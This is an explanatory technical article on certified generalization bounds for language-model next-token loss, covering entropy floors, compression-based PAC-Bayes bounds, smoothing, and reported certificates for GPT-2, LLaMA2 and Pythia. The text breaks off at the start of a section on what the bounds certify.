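# What certified next-token loss bounds for large language models say about their behaviour

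## Next-token loss and what it means to certify it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The less probability the model gave to what actually came next, the higher its next-token loss. Developers train language models to reduce this loss, and they normally report it as measured on a sample of text. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that the model's average loss over the process that produced the sample, not just over the sample itself, is below a stated value. Researchers had such proofs for image classifiers some years before they had them for language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bounds for large language models that were better than the loss from random guessing.

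### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. English text runs to roughly four characters per token. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, holds about 50,000 tokens, and that of Meta's first LLaMA models about 32,000. Prediction is autoregressive, meaning that the model goes through the text from left to right and at each position outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Measuring loss involves no generation at all. The model runs over text that already exists, and one records the probability it gave to each token that in fact comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ the loss is

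$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is measured in bits per token with base-2 logarithms and in nats per token with natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Their losses are 1, 1, 2 and 4 bits, so the average loss is 2 bits. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of about 20 bits, and one with probability zero has an infinite loss, which makes it hard to prove an upper limit on the average.

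Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, or *e* to the power of the loss in nats. The four-token text has a perplexity of 4, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among four tokens at every step. The average loss doesn't show that the model gave two of the tokens a probability of one half and another a much lower probability.

Certified values vary widely. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues proved a limit of 12.12 bits per token (a perplexity of about 4,450) for a heavily compressed GPT-2. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a limit of 4.28 bits per token (a perplexity of about 19) for LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. Each one-bit reduction in loss halves the perplexity because the scale is logarithmic. Per-token figures also depend on how the vocabulary divides text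 into tokens, so they are directly comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

### The entropy floor and excess loss

No predictor can bring the loss on natural text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, suppose a report of a fair coin toss breaks off just before the result. A perfect predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome and has a loss of 1 bit. A model that assigns 3/4 to heads and 1/4 to tails has a loss of 0.42 bits when the next word is "heads" and 2 bits when it is "tails", for an average of 1.21 bits. The coin's randomness accounts for 1 bit of that average, and the model's error accounts for the other 0.21.

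The same split holds for any true distribution $p$ over next tokens and any model distribution $q$:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, which is the expected next-token loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, and its average over contexts is the entropy floor. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions agree. Its average over contexts is the excess loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor, so more parameters and training data can shrink only the excess.

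The excess indicates how good a model is, but it can't be determined from the loss alone. Suppose a context allows exactly one continuation, and a model gives it a probability of 43%. The loss is about 1.2 bits, as with the coin, but here all of it is excess.

Separating the two requires knowing the floor, which nobody knows for natural text. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of printed English by having people guess the next letter. His estimate was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for sequences of 100 letters, according to *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009). At four letters per token, that is very roughly 2.4 to 5.2 bits per token, and the certified 4.28 falls within this range.

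Language models have tightened only the upper end of such estimates. Since the KL term cannot be negative, a model's expected loss on a body of text is an upper limit on that text's entropy. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 short stories from Reddit and obtained 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. They report lower entropy rates for children's stories and higher ones for poetry, so English has no single floor. The floor also depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor may use. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tracked the loss of four models as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On a large web corpus the loss was still falling at that length, although on poems it seemed to level off. They point out that the web result is consistent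 with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as the context lengthens. The result does not prove the conjecture, because entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes, and a trend over finite lengths may not hold in the limit.

Researchers can also estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes, fit a curve of the form "constant plus terms that vanish with scale", and take the constant as the floor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, did this for images and video but wrote that they could not get a meaningful estimate for natural language, even from the largest language models of the time. Later estimates of the constant are not much more reliable. In the fits of Barkeshli,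 Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, the constant depends on which variable they hold fixed. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted two standard formulas to the same 117 training runs on program code. The formulas matched the data with mean errors of 1.03% and 0.82%, but implied floors of 0.22 and zero. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the floor as an assumption and varies it from an extrapolated 0.593 bits per byte to 0.638, the best loss among its reference models.

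A model's excess loss is at most the certified value minus the floor, so a useful upper bound on the excess requires a lower bound on the floor. If someone could show that the floor for the relevant text is at least 3 bits per token, a certificate of 4.28 would cap the excess at 1.28. The losses of actual models give only upper bounds on the floor, and extrapolated constants are too unstable to rely on. Entropy cannot be negative, so the certificate does cap the excess at 4.28 bits, but this adds nothing to the certified loss itself. Estimates of the floor have been more useful for showing the minimum by which models could still improve. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018), for instance, put the best models on a standard word-prediction benchmark at least 0.89 bits per word above the floor.

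### What a certificate asserts

The empirical loss is the loss measured on the data in hand. The expected loss is the average loss over the process that generated the data, and the difference between the two is the generalization gap. A model that had memorized its training text could have a very low empirical loss and a much higher expected one. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) divide the loss on new data into three parts: the irreducible entropy, the model's excess loss over that entropy on its training data, and the generalization gap. The first two add up to the training loss, which anyone with the model and the data can measure, so only the gap needs a theorem. One can therefore certify a loss without knowing the entropy, but the certificate doesn't show how much of the loss is entropy and how much is excess.

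In words, the certificates take this form:

> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, expected loss ≤ empirical loss + complexity penalty.

The penalty grows with the compressed size of the model and shrinks as the amount of data increases. The small number δ is the chance that the sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. Whoever computes the bound chooses δ, and Finzi and colleagues use 0.01. This gives 99% confidence, meaning that if one repeated the whole procedure on many fresh data sets, the stated limit would be wrong in at most about one case in a hundred. It does not mean that 99% of tokens have a low loss or that 99% of the model's answers are right. The quantity on the left is also an average, so single tokens can have a much higher loss. Some certificates average over whole new documents, and others only over newly drawn next tokens after contexts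 already in the data.

The penalty is the hard part. Classical learning theory measured the richness of the whole family of functions a network could represent, using quantities such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and the resulting bounds were typically useless for large networks. Such networks can fit even data with randomly assigned labels. Some settings of their parameters fit the training data but fail on everything else, and a guarantee that treats every setting alike has to allow for those. Counting parameters has the same problem, since modern language models have, according to Finzi and colleagues, hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) observed in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that the more refined analyses available then did no better than naive parameter counting.

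PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by making the penalty depend on the model that training produces. Before looking at the data, one distributes a total weight of 1 over all the models the network could become, giving some more than others. The penalty is small if the trained model received a lot of weight. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the idea with a polynomial of order 150, which can fit pure noise but still describes simple data sensibly when given a preference for low-order terms. A poor choice of weights makes the bound looser, but it remains valid.

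A convenient way to weight the models is to favour those with short descriptions, so that the penalty depends on the size of the compressed file instead of the number of parameters. Short files can describe only comparatively few models, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large body of data by luck. A network with a hundred million parameters can therefore have a small penalty if it compresses well and still predicts well after compression. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this approach to obtain the first informative bounds for modern image networks. The language-model certificates use the same principle, but mostly with a simpler relative of PAC-Bayes that applies to one trained model instead of a random draw from a collection of models.

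### When a certificate is vacuous

A predictor that ignores the text and gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability has a loss of exactly $\log_2 V$ bits on any text, which is 15.62 bits for the GPT-2 vocabulary and 14.97 bits for the LLaMA vocabulary. A certificate is vacuous if it is no better than this, because uniform guessing achieves this loss without any training. In nats, the threshold is about 11.

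| Quantity | Bits per token | Nats per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, LLaMA2-7B (compressed) | 4.28 | 2.97 | 19 |
| Measured loss on held-out text, ordinary GPT-2 | 4.35 | 3.01 | 20 |
| Certificate, GPT-2 (heavily compressed) | 12.12 | 8.40 | 4,450 |
| Uniform guessing, LLaMA vocabulary | 14.97 | 10.38 | 32,000 |
| Uniform guessing, GPT-2 vocabulary | 15.62 | 10.83 | 50,000 |
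| Certificate, ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 49.05 | 2 × 10²¹ |

The two rows for ordinary GPT-2, both from the first paper by Lotfi and colleagues, show that calling a bound "vacuous" describes the proof, not how well the model predicts. The network predicted held-out text with a loss of 4.35 bits, but the best limit they could prove for it was 70.76 bits because its file was too large relative to the data. The heavily compressed version has a much lower proven limit but predicts much worse, with a measured loss of 10.53 bits.

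Every number in the table concerns probabilities assigned to existing text, but most people who ask for a guarantee about a language model want to know whether the text it writes will be fluent, correct or safe. The researchers who prove the bounds acknowledge this difference. Lotfi and colleagues caution that generalization bounds may fail to capture problems such as bias, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that limiting the gap in quality between generated and natural text may be more relevant than limiting the loss on natural text. Suppose the proof is sound and the certified number is 4.28 bits. Which statements about the model's outputs follow from it, and what further premises does each need?

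## How the bounds are derived and what values they reach

The certified bound of 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B has a proof that fits on a page. The proof combines a classical inequality about averages with a rule for dividing the permitted chance of failure among all the models training could have produced. Later papers improved the result by counting more data points and replacing a worst-case range with the measured spread of the losses.

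### The finite-hypothesis bound

Take a single model $h$, fixed before anyone collects the data, and $m$ documents drawn independently. Let $\hat R(h)$ be the model's average loss on those documents and $R(h)$ its expected loss. Suppose that the loss on any document lies in an interval of width $\Delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the sample makes the model look better than it is by $t$ or more:

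$$P\big(R(h) \ge \hat R(h) + t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2mt^2}{\Delta^2}\right).$$

With 10,000 documents and a range of 19 bits, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that the expected loss exceeds the measured loss by more than 0.23 bits. This calculation is enough to certify a model's expected loss if the documents played no part in its training, as with a held-out test set.

The inequality doesn't apply directly to a model's loss on its own training data, because training selected the model for its low loss on those documents. If a million candidate models each have a small chance of scoring better on the training documents than they would on new ones, some of them probably will, and training tends to pick them.

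The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once. Before looking at the data, one gives each model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allows the inequality for $h$ to fail with probability $P(h)\,\delta$. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives each model its own margin:

$$t(h) = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h) + \log 1/\delta}{2m}}.$$

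By the union bound, the probability that at least one inequality fails is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies $R(h) \le \hat R(h) + t(h)$, including the one training chose. The margin $t(h)$ is the complexity penalty, and its logarithms are natural. The argument requires a countable list of candidates, and neural networks stored on a computer meet this condition because each is one of a finite number of possible files.

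The weights $P(h)$, called the prior, can favour short files. Suppose every possible model has a binary code and no code is the beginning of another, as with the four codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. Giving each code of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$ yields 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 here, which add up to 1. For any such set of codes the sum is at most 1. Lotfi and colleagues define the prior by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. For a file of $S$ bits,

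$$\log 1/P(h) \le S\log 2 + 2\log S.$$

The term $2\log S$ accounts for marking where the file ends and is negligible, at about 47 nats for a file of 14 billion bits. Without it and the equally small $\log 1/\delta$, the penalty is approximately $\Delta\sqrt{S\log 2/(2m)}$. The penalty therefore depends on the range of the loss and the number of model bits per data point, doubling when the file is four times as large and halving when there is four times as much data.

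The file also has to include anything the researchers tune on the data. Ordinary settings add little to its size, since a choice among eight values takes three bits.

A PAC-Bayes bound has a similar form but certifies something else. For a loss between 0 and 1, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives the standard inequality, which in the present notation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

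Here $Q$ is a distribution over models, chosen after seeing the data, and the bound applies to the average loss of models drawn from it. A typical $Q$ is the trained network with random noise added to its weights. If many nearby networks predict about equally well, $Q$ can be wide, which gives it a smaller KL divergence from the prior than a narrow $Q$ and so lowers the penalty. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model $h$, the KL divergence becomes $\log 1/P(h)$ and the two bounds agree up to a small logarithmic term. People normally run one fixed network rather than a new noisy copy for each query, so the finite-hypothesis bound better matches how language models are used.

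### Prediction smoothing

Both inequalities need a loss with a limited range, and next-token loss has none, because a model can give the correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues solve this by mixing the model's prediction with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

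Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so no token can have a loss above $\log_2(V/\alpha)$. The smallest possible loss, when the model was certain and right, is $-\log_2(1-\alpha+\alpha/V)$. Subtracting the smallest from the largest gives the range

$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most $-\log_2(1-\alpha)$ bits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the trade-off looks like this:

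| α | Range Δ (bits) | Largest increase in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.9 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 1.0 |

More smoothing reduces the penalty, which is proportional to $\Delta$, but worsens the predictions. After training each model, Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 0.5 and kept the one with the lowest certificate. $\Delta$ shrinks slowly because it depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm, so even heavy smoothing leaves it above 15 bits. Most of the reduction in the penalty has to come from a smaller file or more data.

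The certificate covers only the smoothed predictor. With $\alpha = 0.1$, generating text from this predictor would mean drawing one token in ten, on average, uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which nobody does in practice. The unsmoothed model may well have a lower average loss, but the proof does not bound its expected loss, which could in principle be infinite.

One could also bound a different loss, such as the margin loss in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026). Under this loss, training stops pushing the tokens' likelihoods apart once they differ by a set margin. Bounding it does not limit perplexity.

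### Documents as data points

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent data points, and successive tokens are not independent. In their first paper, Lotfi and colleagues therefore used whole documents as the data points and defined the loss on a document as its average loss per token. This simplifies the statistics, but the model must fit in a very small file to keep the penalty low. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten million documents and the loss has a range of 19 bits. A penalty of 1.6 bits per token then allows a file of about 205,000 bits, or 26 kilobytes. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, which would take up 248 million bits at two bits each. The penalty would then be about 56 bits per token, far above the 15.62 bits per token of uniform guessing.

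A network that fits into a few tens of kilobytes can't be made by compressing GPT-2 after training. Lotfi and colleagues instead trained a GPT-2-style network from scratch in a form that is compressible by construction, which they call SubLoRA. It combines two existing methods:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), normally a fine-tuning method, keeps a weight matrix at its starting value and trains only a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the full matrix.
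- Subspace training stores a short list of numbers $w$ and expands it into a much longer list by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix $P$.

In SubLoRA the expanded list supplies the entries of the thin matrices, so the full parameters are

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the random starting point. A random seed regenerates both $\theta_0$ and $P$, so the file only has to contain $w$ and a few settings. The researchers tried lists of between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers. Towards the end of training they rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 levels, and then stored the result with arithmetic coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes.

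They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens, and obtained the following results for the 124-million-parameter architecture:

| Method | Certificate (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) | Certified limit on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
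| Uncompressed architecture | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | – | 99.99% |

Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable guess is wrong. LoRA alone gives a non-vacuous limit on the loss but a vacuous one on this error. (The second paper by Lotfi and colleagues describes the LoRA-only limit on the loss as vacuous, which the value of 13.09 contradicts.)

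The SubLoRA certificate is only 1.59 bits above the validation loss, so the proof's penalty raises the bound comparatively little. Most of the increase comes from compression, and even a proof with no penalty couldn't certify this network at much below 10.5 bits.

To save computation, Lotfi and colleagues measured the loss on a random subsample of 10,000 training documents rather than on all of them. This cut the running time from three days on eight graphics processors to 45 minutes on one. Subsampling adds another Hoeffding term to the bound, to account for the chance that the subsample is unrepresentative of the training set. With a 5% allowance for that chance and a range of 19 bits, the term is the 0.23 bits calculated above.

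They repeated the exercise for four larger architectures with 354 to 849 million parameters and obtained certificates between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models find more compressible solutions and generalize better. All four values are below 12.12, but the largest improvement is 0.17 bits, and the 773-million-parameter model has a worse certificate than the one with 354 million. The limits on top-1 error show no trend with size. But the researchers searched far fewer settings for the larger models, so better certificates may well exist. The results do show that a larger architecture need not have a larger penalty, as it would if the penalty counted parameters.

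### Tokens as data points

The penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of data points, and nine billion tokens make up far fewer documents. In the illustration with ten million documents, treating each token as a data point instead would multiply the number of data points by 900 and divide the penalty by 30. For GPT-2 small at two bits per parameter, the penalty would fall from 56 bits to under 2.

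The obstacle is the dependence between tokens. In their second paper, Lotfi and colleagues get around it by looking at prediction errors instead of the tokens themselves. For a fixed model, let

$$Z_i = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\big|\, x_{<i}\big] + \log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

This is the expected loss on the next token, given the text so far, minus the actual loss. In the earlier example of the fair coin, where the model gives heads a probability of 3/4 and has an expected loss of 1.21 bits, $Z_i$ is 0.79 for heads and −0.79 for tails. The average of $Z_i$ is zero given any earlier text. A sequence with this property is called a martingale difference sequence, and its running total behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The rounds may depend on each other, but the expected gain from the next round is zero whatever happened in the earlier ones.

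Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences. Applying it to each model and then taking the same weighted union bound gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i \mid x_{<i}) \,\big|\, x_{<i}\big] \;\le\; -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;+\; \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log 1/P(h)+\log 1/\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss ranges across positions. The left side averages over next tokens redrawn after the contexts in the data, not over new contexts.

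The paper also lets the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ vary from token to token. A small extra layer in the network sets $\alpha$ from the preceding text, so it can smooth more where the model is likely to be badly wrong. This noticeably lowered the GPT-2 certificates, but it leaves a small gap in the proof. Azuma's inequality in its usual form assumes ranges that are known in advance. That holds for a constant $\alpha$, but an $\alpha$ that depends on the text makes the ranges random, which the printed proof doesn't address. A further union bound over a grid of possible values for $\hat\Delta$ would close the gap and loosen the bound only slightly.

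With so many more data points, extreme compression no longer gives the best bounds. On OpenWebText, a SubLoRA network has a token-level bound of 10.49 bits. A network built from Monarch matrices, a less restrictive format made of products of block-diagonal matrices, reaches 7.65 bits. OpenAI's published GPT-2 small, changed only by rounding its weights after training, has a slightly lower bound of 7.61 bits. The bounds for the larger published versions are higher, at 8.50 bits for 355 million parameters and 10.47 bits for 774 million.

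For Meta's LLaMA models, Lotfi and colleagues used public copies that other researchers had reduced to two, three or four bits per weight with a rounding method called QuIP#. They compressed the files further with gzip and took the resulting size as $S$. They used the 1.2 trillion tokens of the Amber collection as the data and measured the loss on a random subsample. The proof doesn't depend on what Meta trained the models on, which Meta hasn't disclosed, because the inequality holds for every possible model at once, however it was produced. At two bits per weight, the reported bounds are 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for LLaMA2-13B and 6.39 for LLaMA2-70B.

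The last figure, 6.39 bits, is doubtful. The error rates printed next to it in the main table are those of the 70B model's chat version, and a fuller table in the same paper gives 6.40 bits for the chat version and 6.14 for the base model, so the correct value for the base model is probably 6.14. With either value, the largest model has the worst bound, although the paper finds that larger LLaMA models generally have a lower training loss.

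The formula for the penalty explains this. The paper doesn't state the $\alpha$ behind the LLaMA figures, so take 0.05 as an illustration. With a vocabulary of 32,000,

$$\Delta = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{0.95 \times 32{,}000}{0.05}\right) \approx 19.2 \text{ bits}.$$

Seven billion weights at two bits each make a file of 14 billion bits, so the penalty is

$$19.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{14\times10^{9} \times 0.693}{2 \times 1.2\times10^{12}}} \approx 19.2 \times 0.064 \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}.$$

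A model with ten times as many weights has a penalty $\sqrt{10}$ times as large, or about 3.9 bits. Subtracting these estimates from the reported certificates leaves a remainder that covers the measured loss, the effect of smoothing on it and the subsampling term:

| Model (2 bits per weight) | Reported certificate | Estimated penalty | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 1.22 | 3.06 |
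| LLaMA2-13B | 4.51 | 1.66 | 2.85 |
| LLaMA2-70B, main table | 6.39 | 3.86 | 2.53 |
| LLaMA2-70B, fuller table | 6.14 | 3.86 | 2.28 |

The remainder falls as the models grow, as expected if the larger models predict better. The penalty grows faster than the remainder falls, because all three models were trained on the same 1.2 trillion tokens. Reducing the 70B model's penalty to 1.2 bits at the same precision would take ten times as much data.

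The certified error rates support this reading without any assumption about $\alpha$. Top-1 error lies between 0 and 1, so $\Delta$ is 1 and the penalty equals the square root, which is 6.4 percentage points for the 7B model and 20.1 for the 70B. The certified limits in the fuller table are 47.55% for the 7B model and 56.24% for the 70B. Subtracting the penalty leaves about 41% and 36%, so the larger model again does better.

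Precision also affects the certificate as the formula predicts. Storing four bits per weight instead of two makes the models more accurate but doubles the file size, and the certificate rises from 4.28 to 4.49 bits for the 7B model and from 6.14 to 7.33 for the 70B. Certificates are therefore a poor way to rank models, because the order depends as much on file size and the amount of data as on how well the models predict.

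### Using the measured spread of the losses

Hoeffding's and Azuma's inequalities use only the range of the loss, so they allow for losses that jump between the two ends of a 19-bit interval, even if the losses in the data stay close to their predicted values. Finzi and colleagues use a Freedman-type inequality, which replaces most of this worst case with a spread measured on the data.

Let $X_k$ be the loss on token $k$, and let $Y_k$ be a forecast of that loss made from the preceding text alone. Finzi and colleagues take as the forecast the loss that the model itself would expect if its own probabilities were right, which is the entropy of its prediction. For a fixed number $t$ between 0 and $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ limits how far the loss can exceed the forecast, they define

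$$M_k = \exp\Big(t\big(\mathbb{E}[X_k \mid \text{past}] - X_k\big) - v\big(t(Y_k - X_k)\big)\Big), \qquad v(a) = a - \log(1+a).$$

The function $v$ is chosen so that the exponential can be averaged exactly. If $\mu = t(\mathbb{E}[X_k \mid \text{past}] - Y_k)$, then the mean of $M_k$ given the past is $(1-\mu)e^{\mu}$, which is never more than 1. The running product of the $M_k$, starting from 1, therefore never increases in expectation, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms turns this into a limit on the average gap between expected and actual loss.

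For small $a$, $v(a)$ is approximately $a^2/2$, so the limit involves the squared errors of the forecasts. The best $t$ depends on the data, which the proof doesn't permit, so Finzi and colleagues fix a grid $K$ of possible values beforehand and pay for the choice with a union bound. After the usual weighting of models by file size, the result is

$$\text{average gap} \;\le\; \Delta\,\mathcal{C} + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}.$$

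The complexity $\mathcal{C}$ is the model's size in nats per token of data. For $N$ parameters at $b$ bits each and $D$ tokens, it is $(N/D)\,b\log 2$ plus a negligible term. The loss variation $\Sigma$ is at most twice the root mean square error of the forecasts.

In this notation the Azuma penalty is $\Delta\sqrt{\mathcal{C}/2}$. The large factor $\Delta$ now multiplies $\mathcal{C}$ rather than its square root, which makes the $\Delta$ term much smaller when $\mathcal{C}$ is well below 1. The square root remains only in the term with $\Sigma$, which is usually small.

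The full bound also includes smoothing and rounding. Finzi and colleagues find the best $\alpha$ by calculus, approximately $\mathcal{C}/(1+\mathcal{C})$, and substitute it into the formula. For the smoothed and rounded model this gives

$$R_{sq} \le \hat R_h + \mathcal{C}\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + (\hat R_q - \hat R_h),$$

where $\hat R_h$ is the measured loss of the original model and $\hat R_q$ that of the rounded one. Their worked example assumes a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes $\mathcal{C}$ about 1/9:

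| Term | What it accounts for | Value (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{C}\log V$ | model size, multiplied by the loss from uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ | spread of the losses around the forecasts | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ | cost of smoothing | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q - \hat R_h$ | increase in loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

With a typical training loss of about 2 nats, the certified bound in this example would be roughly 3.8 nats (5.5 bits) per token, far below the 11 nats of uniform guessing. The best $\alpha$ is about 0.1, which is heavy smoothing.

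The example takes 0.1 for the loss variation, which is lower than anything the paper's own measurements support. The curve that Finzi and colleagues fitted to their experiments is

$$\Sigma \approx 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54},$$

and it never falls below 0.27. It gives about 0.39 for a model with a billion parameters and 0.31 for one with seven billion. The discrepancy hardly matters, since $\Sigma$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} = 1/3$. With the fitted values the term would be 0.10 to 0.13 nats instead of 0.03, and the total would rise from 1.8 to about 1.9.

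The smoothing term matters more, and Finzi and colleagues consider it pessimistic. It is loose partly because of a simplification at the end of their proof. At $\mathcal{C} = 1/9$, the exact expression, $(1+\mathcal{C})\log(1+\mathcal{C}) - \mathcal{C}\log\mathcal{C}$, is 0.36, while the simplified one, $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$, is 0.47. Using the exact expression would lower the total by about 0.1 nats.

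The experiments used Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints from training. For each size, Finzi and colleagues aimed for the checkpoint trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They rounded the weights to four bits before computing the bound. The certified bound improved with model size, in step with the measured loss. The researchers dropped the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed, and interpolated the values for the two smallest models because too few early checkpoints existed.

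The Pythia certificates improve with model size while the LLaMA2 certificates get worse, mainly because of the amount of data per parameter. In the Pythia comparison, the data grow in proportion to the model, so $\mathcal{C}$ stays at about 0.14. The two largest terms, $\mathcal{C}\log V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$, therefore total roughly 2 nats at every size, while the measured loss, the rounding error and the loss variation all fall as the models grow. The LLaMA2 models all share one data set, so the number of tokens per parameter drops from about 170 for the 7B model to 17 for the 70B.

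The newer inequality would improve the LLaMA2 certificates without changing their order. This calculation uses two bits per weight, 1.2 trillion tokens and an assumed loss variation of 0.3 nats, since nobody has reported a value for these models. The terms for model size and smoothing together would fall from about 1.3 bits to 0.3 for the 7B model and from 3.9 to 1.9 for the 70B. The 70B model's total would still be about 1.6 bits higher, which is twice its apparent advantage in measured loss.

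To make the penalty itself shrink with scale, the compressed size of a model would have to grow more slowly than its training data. Finzi and colleagues argue that it does, using a method called prequential coding. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token using a code based on the network's predictions, and both then train their networks on that token. They continue in this way through the whole data set. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses recorded along the way, and at the end the receiver has both the data and the trained model. Subtracting the length that the data would need with the trained model already in hand leaves an estimate of the information in the model:

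$$\text{information in the model} \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(\text{loss on token } k \text{ during training} - \text{loss on token } k \text{ after training}\big).$$

For the Pythia models, the prequential figure grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It is larger than the four-bit file for every model tested, so the resulting bounds are worse. The fitted curves cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters, and beyond that point the prequential figure would give the smaller penalty if the trend continues.

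These prequential values are less firmly established than the others. The subtraction gives a valid upper limit on the information in the model only if, given the trained model, the data has no shorter description than the one based on the model's predictions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the length they subtract is an estimate and not a strict lower bound. The values from four-bit files don't depend on this assumption, because anyone can measure the size of a file.

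## What exactly is certified, and what it shows about learning

The certificate of 4.28 bits for LLaMA2-7B is narrow. It applies to a version of the model with its weights rounded to two bits and some uniform noise mixed into its predictions. The text is the Amber collection, with the next token at each position redrawn from whatever process produced the text. With 95% confidence, the model's average loss on the redrawn tokens is at most 4.28 bits. The restrictions to this version of the model, these contexts, this corpus and an average all limit what a user can infer, but the certificate still proves that the model learned something general.

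### The model covered

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that the LLaMA2 certificates hold for the quantized versions and may not hold for the original models.

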